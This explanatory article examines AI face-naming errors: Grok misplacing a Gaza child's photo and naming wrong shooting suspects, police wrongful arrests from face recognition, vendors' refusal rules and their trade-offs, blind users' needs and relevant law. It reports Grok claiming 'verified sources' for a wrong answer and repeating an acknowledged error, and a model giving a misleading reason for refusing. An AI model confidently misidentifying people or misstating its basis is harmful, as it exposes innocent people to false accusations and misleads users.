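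Misbar (2026) reports that Grove woke to find his personal and business Facebook pages full of accusations, and that Meta shut down his account. People searched for the name, so neither man had to look like the picture. A wrong name can therefore harm anyone who has that name, as well as the person whose photo started the search. The sharpness of the artificial portrait probably contributed too. Hany Farid, an expert on digital images, told NPR that an AI-enhanced picture can be clear but useless for identifying anyone.

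### Users who trust a wrong name

People misled by a wrong name may repeat it in good faith and harm others before they learn of the mistake. In August 2025 the French lawmaker Aymeric Caron posted a photo of Mariam Dawwas, an underfed nine-year-old girl in Gaza. Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025) reports that Grok said the photo showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old photographed in Yemen in 2018. Users who believed Grok accused Caron of spreading disinformation, although his photo was genuine.

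Mariam weighed nine kilograms, down from 25 before the war. The wrong name gave people a reason to dismiss the picture of her condition. The French newspaper Libération faced accusations of manipulation after Grok gave the wrong location for another photo of a starving child in Gaza. DW found further errors, including a reply that attributed a viral picture of a girl begging for food in Gaza to Iraq in 2014.

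When a user challenged the answer about Mariam, Grok replied that it based its answers on "verified sources". It later acknowledged the mistake, but again placed the photo in Yemen the next day. A correction in one conversation is weak evidence that a model will answer correctly in the next. Asking a second chatbot might not have helped, because Le Chat, from the French company Mistral AI, also placed the photo in Yemen, even though Mistral had trained it partly on articles from AFP, the agency that took the photo.

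Professional users make these mistakes too. After Kirk's death, a sheriff's office in Utah reposted a picture of the suspect before realising that AI had altered his clothes and face, according to a CBS News analysis. The analysis also identified ten Grok posts that named the wrong suspect. Grok eventually issued a correction, but the wrong person's name and face were already circulating.

S. Shyam Sundar, a professor at Penn State University, told CBS News that people often consider AI less biased than a stranger on social media. This would explain why a chatbot's endorsement can add credibility to a rumour that millions have already seen, but the experiment with labelled face pairs found no such extra trust in machines.

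The confidence of an answer matters most to users because they have to decide whether to act on it. Caron's critics received a name with a date, a place and a list of news outlets, which looked like a finished fact-check. They would have had nothing to post if the answer had been "I can't tell who this is."

### When police treat resemblance as identity

The most serious harm comes from police face recognition searches. Celebrity recognition has no documented equivalent, but the police cases show what can happen when someone in authority accepts a lookalike as the right person.

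Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* describes how police in Fargo, North Dakota, searched for a woman who had used a false ID to withdraw money from banks. Their software identified her as Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. A detective compared Lipps's driving licence and social media photos with footage of the thief and concluded from her face, build and hair that they were the same woman. Nobody from the department spoke to Lipps before US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025.

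The software found that Lipps resembled the thief, and the detective agreed, but neither established where she had been at the time of the thefts. Bank records showed that she had been more than 1,200 miles away. The case collapsed on Christmas Eve, after she had spent nearly six months in jail and lost her house, her car and her dog.

Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that software in Jacksonville, Florida, flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match" for a man selling a stolen car. Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work. He spent 86 days in custody and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office denied that face recognition had been the deciding factor.

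Anyone who read the score as a probability could easily have thought the identification was stronger than it was. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs a face database that Jacksonville police can search, maintains that results are never "matches" and always require independent investigation, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

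Reason identified only one other investigative step in Richardson's case, a photo line-up shown to the witness and his brother. A line-up places the suspect's photo among photos of people known to be innocent, called fillers. Police normally treat a witness's choice of the suspect as new evidence, but when the suspect was found by software, that choice may only repeat the software's mistake.

The ACLU explains why in a lawsuit over another Florida arrest, which Reason quotes. An innocent person whom the software returns "will, by algorithmic design, resemble the actual perpetrator". Police then choose fillers who resemble that person, so the fillers may look much less like the perpetrator. A witness who looks for the face closest to the one they remember will therefore tend to pick the software's candidate.

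An invented example shows how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time, and an innocent suspect whom police found in some other way 10% of the time. If the suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the line-up, the chance of guilt after a witness picks them is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 86%

If software instead chose the innocent suspect for resembling the culprit, and witnesses picked such a lookalike 40% of the time, the chance of guilt would fall to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 60%. A second witness who picked the same photo would raise it to 97% in the ordinary case but only 69% with the lookalike, even if the two witnesses erred independently. They may not, since the same resemblance would mislead both. Starting from even odds also favors the software, because a search of millions of photos could return a lookalike even if the culprit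 is not among them.

Alibi evidence such as bank records and time cards does not depend on a person's face, so it can expose an error that a detective and several witnesses have all repeated.

US police have arrested at least 15 people since 2019 after faulty face recognition results, according to the ACLU. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* refers to over a dozen cases in recent years. The true number could be higher, because a wrongly arrested person may never learn that police used the software or may have no record of being somewhere else.

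### Why cases cannot give a rate

Calculating an error rate from documented cases requires knowing how many faces the software processed and how many wrong names went unreported. Companies publish neither figure. Suppose an assistant receives a million photos of private people a day and gives a celebrity's name to 0.1% of them, or 1,000 a day. If one in 100,000 of these errors becomes a news story, a story will appear about every 100 days. An assistant with ten times the error rate would produce the same number of stories if each error were a tenth as likely to be reported.

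Grok may feature prominently in these reports partly because its replies on X are public, and users can share a ridiculous one within minutes. Most other assistants answer in private, so their mistakes become known only if a user publishes them. Grok may well name people more readily than its competitors, as it did in the Forbes test, but the number of stories about it doesn't measure how much more often it is wrong.

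News value also distorts comparisons between demographic groups. Thirlwall's article was about racism and appeared during anti-racism protests. If MSN had confused two white members of a band in an article about their new single, few newspapers would have reported it. A collection of reported cases could therefore make errors involving women of colour look relatively more common than they are. It could also omit errors that these women have stopped reporting because, as Thirlwall complained, they happen all the time.

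Incident databases inherit these gaps and can add errors. OECD's *Microsoft's AI Editor Causes Job Losses and Misidentification Incident at MSN News* (2020), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, records that the MSN system "misidentified" the singers, but Microsoft said the software merely chose another photo from the page. Anyone who counted such entries as face recognition failures would include a case that may not have involved face recognition.

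Ordinary wrong names leave even less of a record. If an archive's software labels a spectator at a football match as a minor actor, the spectator will probably never know, and the actor has no reason to search for the clip. An editor who notices will just correct the label. The friend with the holiday photo may laugh at the actor's name, show it to the woman and forget about it.

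## Rules and safeguards meant to prevent wrong names

People rarely complain about wrong names they never see, so developers get little feedback and have to prevent these errors in advance. They do this mainly with rules about when software may name someone. Some assistants never name anyone from a face, while others name public figures. Some companies sell celebrity recognition only to approved customers and provide a score with each name.

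### What the developers' documents allow

According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to sending images to Claude, the model cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so. The guide makes no exception for celebrities. AWS's *Image understanding limitations* gives the same rule for Nova, Amazon's family of vision-language models, but another Amazon product, Rekognition, still returns celebrities' names.

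OpenAI began with a similar refusal. Before releasing GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, it trained the model not to say who was in a photo or whether two photos showed the same person. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the model refused more than 98% of identification requests in internal tests, and that its accuracy at naming people fell to 0%. The tests used photos of celebrities, members of Congress, and OpenAI employees, who represented private people. In the same document, OpenAI left open whether models should identify public figures such as Alan Turing.

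OpenAI still trained its models to refuse identification requests in April 2025. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025), both models scored a perfect 1.00 on ordinary identification requests. On requests designed to get around the refusal, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and the older o1 0.77.

OpenAI's later documents are less clear. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reports image tests for hate, extremism and self-harm but none for identifying people. The *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid face recognition databases without consent and real-time identification of people in public spaces, but have no explicit rule about naming the person in an uploaded photo. The *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations, including rotated text and fisheye pictures, none of which concerns people's identities. ChatGPT may well still refuse to name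 someone, as it did with the Druski image in March 2026, but users can't tell from these documents whether it will.

Google has moved from a tightly controlled product to a more permissive one. Before launching its celebrity service, it commissioned an assessment from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. According to BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), Google planned to require customers to work in entertainment, media or sport, declare an acceptable use, and process only professionally filmed material. Celebrities could ask Google to remove them from the list. Google Cloud shut down the photo version of the service on 16 September 2025.

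Gemini, which Google recommends to customers of the video version, readily names public figures. Max Woolf compared six models for the blog minimaxir in July 2025. He also tried Gemini on more photos of public figures and found it roughly 90% accurate or better, though this is one user's estimate and covers only famous faces. Google Cloud's celebrity opt-out form applies to the two older services, so an actor who filled it in has no assurance that Gemini won't name them.

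The public replies of xAI's Grok are a better guide to whether it will name people in photos than any written rule. Grok has named politicians, entertainers and private people in news photos, often wrongly.

Microsoft limits celebrity recognition to customers who work directly with one of its account teams, and only for uses they selected when they registered. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reports that the terms for the OpenAI models Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud once barred every user from identifying people by their faces. The 2024 version of those terms kept a complete ban for US police but restricted police in other countries less.

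### Deciding who is public

The argument for letting an assistant name only public figures assumes that naming them does little harm, that naming a private person can do a lot, and that the assistant can tell public figures from private people.

The last assumption is reasonable when people ask questions in writing. Under the privacy rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ChatGPT may give out a mayor's office phone number but not her personal one. The user has already identified the mayor, so the model can establish that she holds public office before deciding what to share.

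Nothing in a holiday photo shows that the woman in it is a private person, so the model has to choose a name first and can then check only whether that name belongs to a public figure. If it mistakes her for a famous actor, the name passes the check because the actor is a public figure.

Suppose a model sees 1,000 photos of private people. It associates 960 of them with no name, 30 with their own names, and 10 with the names of celebrities they resemble. The 30 may run local businesses and appear in many captioned pictures. Perfect enforcement of the public-figures-only rule would block the 30 correct names but not the 10 wrong ones, so every name a private person still received would be wrong.

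The rule does nothing to prevent lookalike errors, so developers cannot count it as a safeguard against them. They still have reason to keep it because it protects privacy. The friend who receives the actor's name learns nothing private about the woman.

Public figures are also hard to define. BSR found no agreed definition of "celebrity" and advised Google to include only people who had deliberately sought a role in public life. Google planned to limit its list to people whose main profession involves voluntarily attracting media attention. That would exclude Ahmed al Ahmed, who became known around the world for taking a gun from an attacker. An assistant has no such list, so its developer would have to teach it who counts as a public figure.

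Errors may be more common for people who are only somewhat famous. In 2023 Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times that the company's model might make up a name for "someone on the threshold of being famous", or give one technology executive the name of another. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reprints the interview. The training data may include enough captioned photos of such a person for a model to produce a name, but too few for it to have learned the right one.

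Naming public figures in film stills and concert photos usually does little harm. BSR warns, however, that celebrities face harassment on a much larger scale than most private people, and it considers mainstream films much safer material than news, users' uploads or security footage. An actor photographed at a political protest might have good reason not to want to be named, even correctly.

### Stricter evidence and lower stakes

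Defenders of the rule can reply that the identification step is at fault and that developers should require better evidence before giving a name. Developers of a dedicated system can raise the threshold, but that adds misses and does less to stop lookalikes. In Rathgeb and colleagues' test, 17% of the celebrity doubles still passed the strictest setting.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll told BuzzFeed News that confidence scores are specific to a model and the way its developers trained it, so an operator cannot assume that a threshold of 99 will work the same way in another product.

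A vision-language model has no threshold to raise, but its developer could ask it the same question several times and accept only a consistent answer, which would remove some random guesses. This would probably not help the woman in the holiday photo, because she resembles the actor just as much each time. A model can also repeat a wrong name, as InternVL3.5 did when it gave the name "Park Yohan" ten times for members of BTS.

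Developers could instead train the model to abstain unless something besides the face supports the name, such as a caption, a film credit or the name on a player's shirt. A stranger who happens to look like an actor is unlikely to appear in a photo with a caption naming that actor. A film-festival banner would not be enough, because it doesn't name the person. Captions can also be false, and a tribute singer's page carries both the star's name and a face made up to look like the star's. Requiring a caption would also leave many real celebrities unnamed, because people often ask about photos that don't have one.

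The best defence of the rule may be that most questions about celebrities don't matter much. If someone wants to know who played the villain in a film and gets the wrong actor, they lose a minute. Woolf ranks identifying public figures well outside the ten worst harms from language models.

A simple calculation shows what the stakes imply. Let P be the probability that a name is right, B the benefit of giving a right name, and H the harm of giving a wrong one, both compared with giving no name. Giving the name is worthwhile if P × B is greater than (1 − P) × H, which means

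P > H / (B + H)

If a wrong name does as much harm as a right name does good, the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong name is 99 times as harmful, as it might easily be in a photo of a murder suspect, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. AWS reasons similarly when it suggests a threshold of 80 for a personal photo collection and 99 for checking an employee's face alongside a badge, although those are similarity scores, not probabilities.

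This supports a rule that depends on the picture, under which an assistant might name actors in film stills but nobody in footage of a crime. But an assistant often cannot tell what the user will do with the answer. A question about a photo of a hungry child looks harmless, but Grok's wrong answer to one gave people a reason to accuse a politician of spreading disinformation. The calculation also needs a value for P, which would have to come from the missing tests on private people.

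### What each safeguard costs

Most safeguards against wrong names cause some other error or leave part of the problem in place.

| Safeguard | Error it reduces | Error it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Name nobody | Wrong names and celebrity mix-ups | Misses every celebrity |
| Name only public figures | Right names for private people, a privacy problem | Leaves lookalike errors; misses some half-famous people |
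| Approve customers | Wrong names for strangers, because fewer strangers appear in the photos | Leaves the matching as it was |
| Let celebrities opt out | Wrong uses of those celebrities' names | Misses those celebrities, by their own choice |
| Raise the threshold | Wrong names, but less so for lookalikes | More misses |
| Set a threshold for each group | The demographic gap in wrong names | Can create a gap in misses |
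| Require a caption | Wrong names based only on resemblance | Misses in photos without captions; errors copied from false captions |
| Have a person check | Some wrong names | Rejects some right names; takes time |
| Write "resembles" | Overconfidence in the answer | Leaves the name in the user's mind |

Approving customers reduces wrong names mainly by changing which photos the service receives. When a larger share of the faces are famous, a larger share of the names returned are correct. This safeguard depends on customers keeping their promises, and BSR noted that Google had limited insight into how they used the service.

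The British police test shows the trade-off in setting a separate threshold for each group. If an operator kept the threshold at 0.8 for white men but raised it to 0.9 for black women, who had far more false alarms, the change would eliminate the women's false alarms in the test. But the software would miss 9.9% of listed black women and only 1.2% of listed white men. With a threshold of 0.9 for everyone, it would miss 9.9% of the women and 9.5% of the men. In this case, a single strict threshold treats the two groups more equally than separate ones, but only because the software recognises fewer white men.

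A celebrity service could set a separate match threshold for each name on its list, so it wouldn't have to guess a stranger's race and sex. The vendor would run photos of thousands of private people through the software and require a higher score for any celebrity whose name came up too often. The software would then fail more often to recognize celebrities with many lookalikes. If it confuses women of one race more than others, most of the additional misses would involve famous women of that race.

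Human checking only partly prevents wrong names, because checkers make their own mistakes and tend to accept a name already on the screen. It works better when the checker knows the person in the photo. If software mistakes a woman in a holiday photo for an actor, her friend can reject the name at once, but a stranger who finds the photo online cannot.

An assistant could also write that the woman "resembles" the actor, which is honest and true even when she is only a lookalike. But this gives the reader a name to search for, and the reader may begin to see the actor in the photo. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin found that labels sway people's judgements of faces. They did not test hedged labels, which may have a weaker effect.

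People can easily drop a hedge when they repeat an answer. Grok wrote that a photo "appears to show" Michael Mallinson at the scene of Charlie Kirk's shooting, and the hedge did little to offset the false accusation. When the evidence is weak, a description of the person's hair, clothes and surroundings would still be useful without suggesting a name.

### The case for naming people

A refusal deprives blind people of information that sighted people get at a glance. In 2023 Be My Eyes, a company that connects blind users with sighted volunteers, tested an app based on GPT-4V. By September, 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting about 25,000 image descriptions a day, according to OpenAI. Many wanted to know what people looked like, in person and in social media posts. One was moved by descriptions of relatives who had died.

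During the test, the app stopped describing faces and said that it had obscured them for privacy reasons. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, was disappointed because he felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*, Be My Eyes warned users that the app might refuse some pictures of people altogether while the companies looked for a solution. OpenAI then worked on letting the app describe faces without naming anyone, and said it hoped to find a way to let blind people identify others "someday".

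Mosen's argument is strong when a sighted person would recognise the face, such as a president's in a news photo without a caption. Refusing to name the president then denies a blind user information that nearly everybody else has. But a blind user is also less likely to notice a wrong name. The testers complained that the app made errors with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence", such as listing an item that was not on a menu. The app lets users switch to a human volunteer, who could compare the face with other photos of the president.

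Blind users may want to identify friends and relatives more than celebrities. For this, an app could search a short private list of people who had agreed to be on it. With 50 people on the list and a false match rate of one in 10,000, the app would give about 0.5% of strangers a wrong name. Mistakes within a family would be more common because relatives resemble one another. Even so, such a list would help many blind users more than letting the app name film stars, and with much less risk to strangers.

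News archives have a different case for naming people in photos, based on the number of photos involved. In the earlier example of photos from film premieres, an assistant that refused every request would avoid about 100 wrong names, but the archive would lose 87,300 correct ones. The archive could pay people to label the photos, but they would be slow and would also make mistakes.

AWS suggests that media companies use its celebrity tool to compare how often women and men appear in their event photos, and BSR mentions greater media diversity among the possible benefits. But these counts would be skewed if the software missed some groups more often than others. If it missed 10% of famous black women and 1% of famous white men, a broadcaster would undercount its coverage of black women and might wrongly conclude that it had neglected them.

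### Whether refusing everyone removes the gaps

An assistant that never names anyone has a wrong-name rate of zero and a miss rate of 100% for every group, so there is no demographic gap on either measure. This is an improvement for the woman in the holiday photo, because she isn't given the actor's name, whatever her race.

A model that refuses to name people may still recognise some groups better than others, because a refusal changes what it writes more than what it has learned. Its mistakes about identity can also affect other answers, and may have done so when models estimated people's ages. The gaps can reappear whenever a refusal fails, and o1's score of 0.77 suggests that refusals sometimes failed. If the company later allows celebrity naming, users will encounter any gaps the model already had.

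Refusal rates can also differ between groups. OpenAI's figure of more than 98% covers everyone in its tests. If 2% of requests got through, and all of them involved one group that made up a quarter of the photos, refusals would have failed for 8% of that group's photos. Nothing indicates that this happened, but an overall percentage cannot rule it out.

Outside auditors cannot easily measure how often a model gives wrong names if it refuses to name people. The developer can measure this using versions of the model from before the refusal training. It could publish those versions' wrong-name rates by race and sex, for both private people and celebrities, and report refusals in the same way.

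A refusal can also mislead users about why they got no name. Mistral Small 3.2 named Barack Obama, but when Woolf gave it his own photo, it replied that it could not identify people in images. In fact, it could identify some people, but not Woolf. "I don't recognise this person" would have been more accurate, and users would know that the model might still name someone in another photo.

### What the law offers a misnamed person

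Data protection, biometrics and defamation laws each cover part of this problem, but lawmakers did not write any of them with lookalikes in mind.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct or erase data that is wrong. People can demand a correction, so if an archive files the woman's photo under the actor's name, she can ask it to fix the label. A chatbot may have no label to fix, because it generates the name again each time somebody asks, and it can repeat a mistake it has already acknowledged, as Grok did with the photo of Mariam Dawwas. The woman would also have to discover the error before she could complain.

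European law generally restricts the use of biometric data to identify people unless they consent or another exception applies. The EU's AI Act also bans some practices outright. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists bans on the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases and, with exceptions, on real-time identification in public places for law enforcement. Neither of these bans covers someone asking about a single holiday photo.

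Illinois has the best-known biometric law in the United States. It requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting a scan of their face, and people can sue for $1,000 or more without proving any further harm. Knowing Machines' *When I use GenAI products like ChatGPT, can they collect my data?* describes two suits under this law, *Flora v. Prisma Labs* and *P.M. v. OpenAI*. Both concerned how the companies collected data, not whether they gave anybody the wrong name.

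*Zellmer v. Meta*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2024, is closer to the holiday photo example. Clayton Zellmer did not use Facebook, but friends uploaded photos of him, and the company's software converted his face into numbers to compare with those of its users. The court ruled for Meta because those numbers could not identify him. A company that mistook the woman for the actor could argue that its software could not identify the woman either. The actor might have a stronger claim than the woman, because the stored data does identify the actor.

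Defamation law protects people's reputations against false statements. Being mistaken for a film star rarely damages anyone's reputation, so the woman would probably have no case. A false link to a killing, however, clearly could damage Mallinson's reputation. A celebrity might object if software put their name on a stranger's arrest photo, but in the United States a public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

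Proving that the company was at fault is also difficult. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the answer, ChatGPT carried warnings about mistakes, and Walters had not shown fault or any loss. One state trial court does not settle the law, and the case involved no photo. But a person misnamed by a chatbot would face the same questions about warnings, fault and loss. They would be in a better position if other people had believed the accusation and acted on it, as happened to Mallinson.
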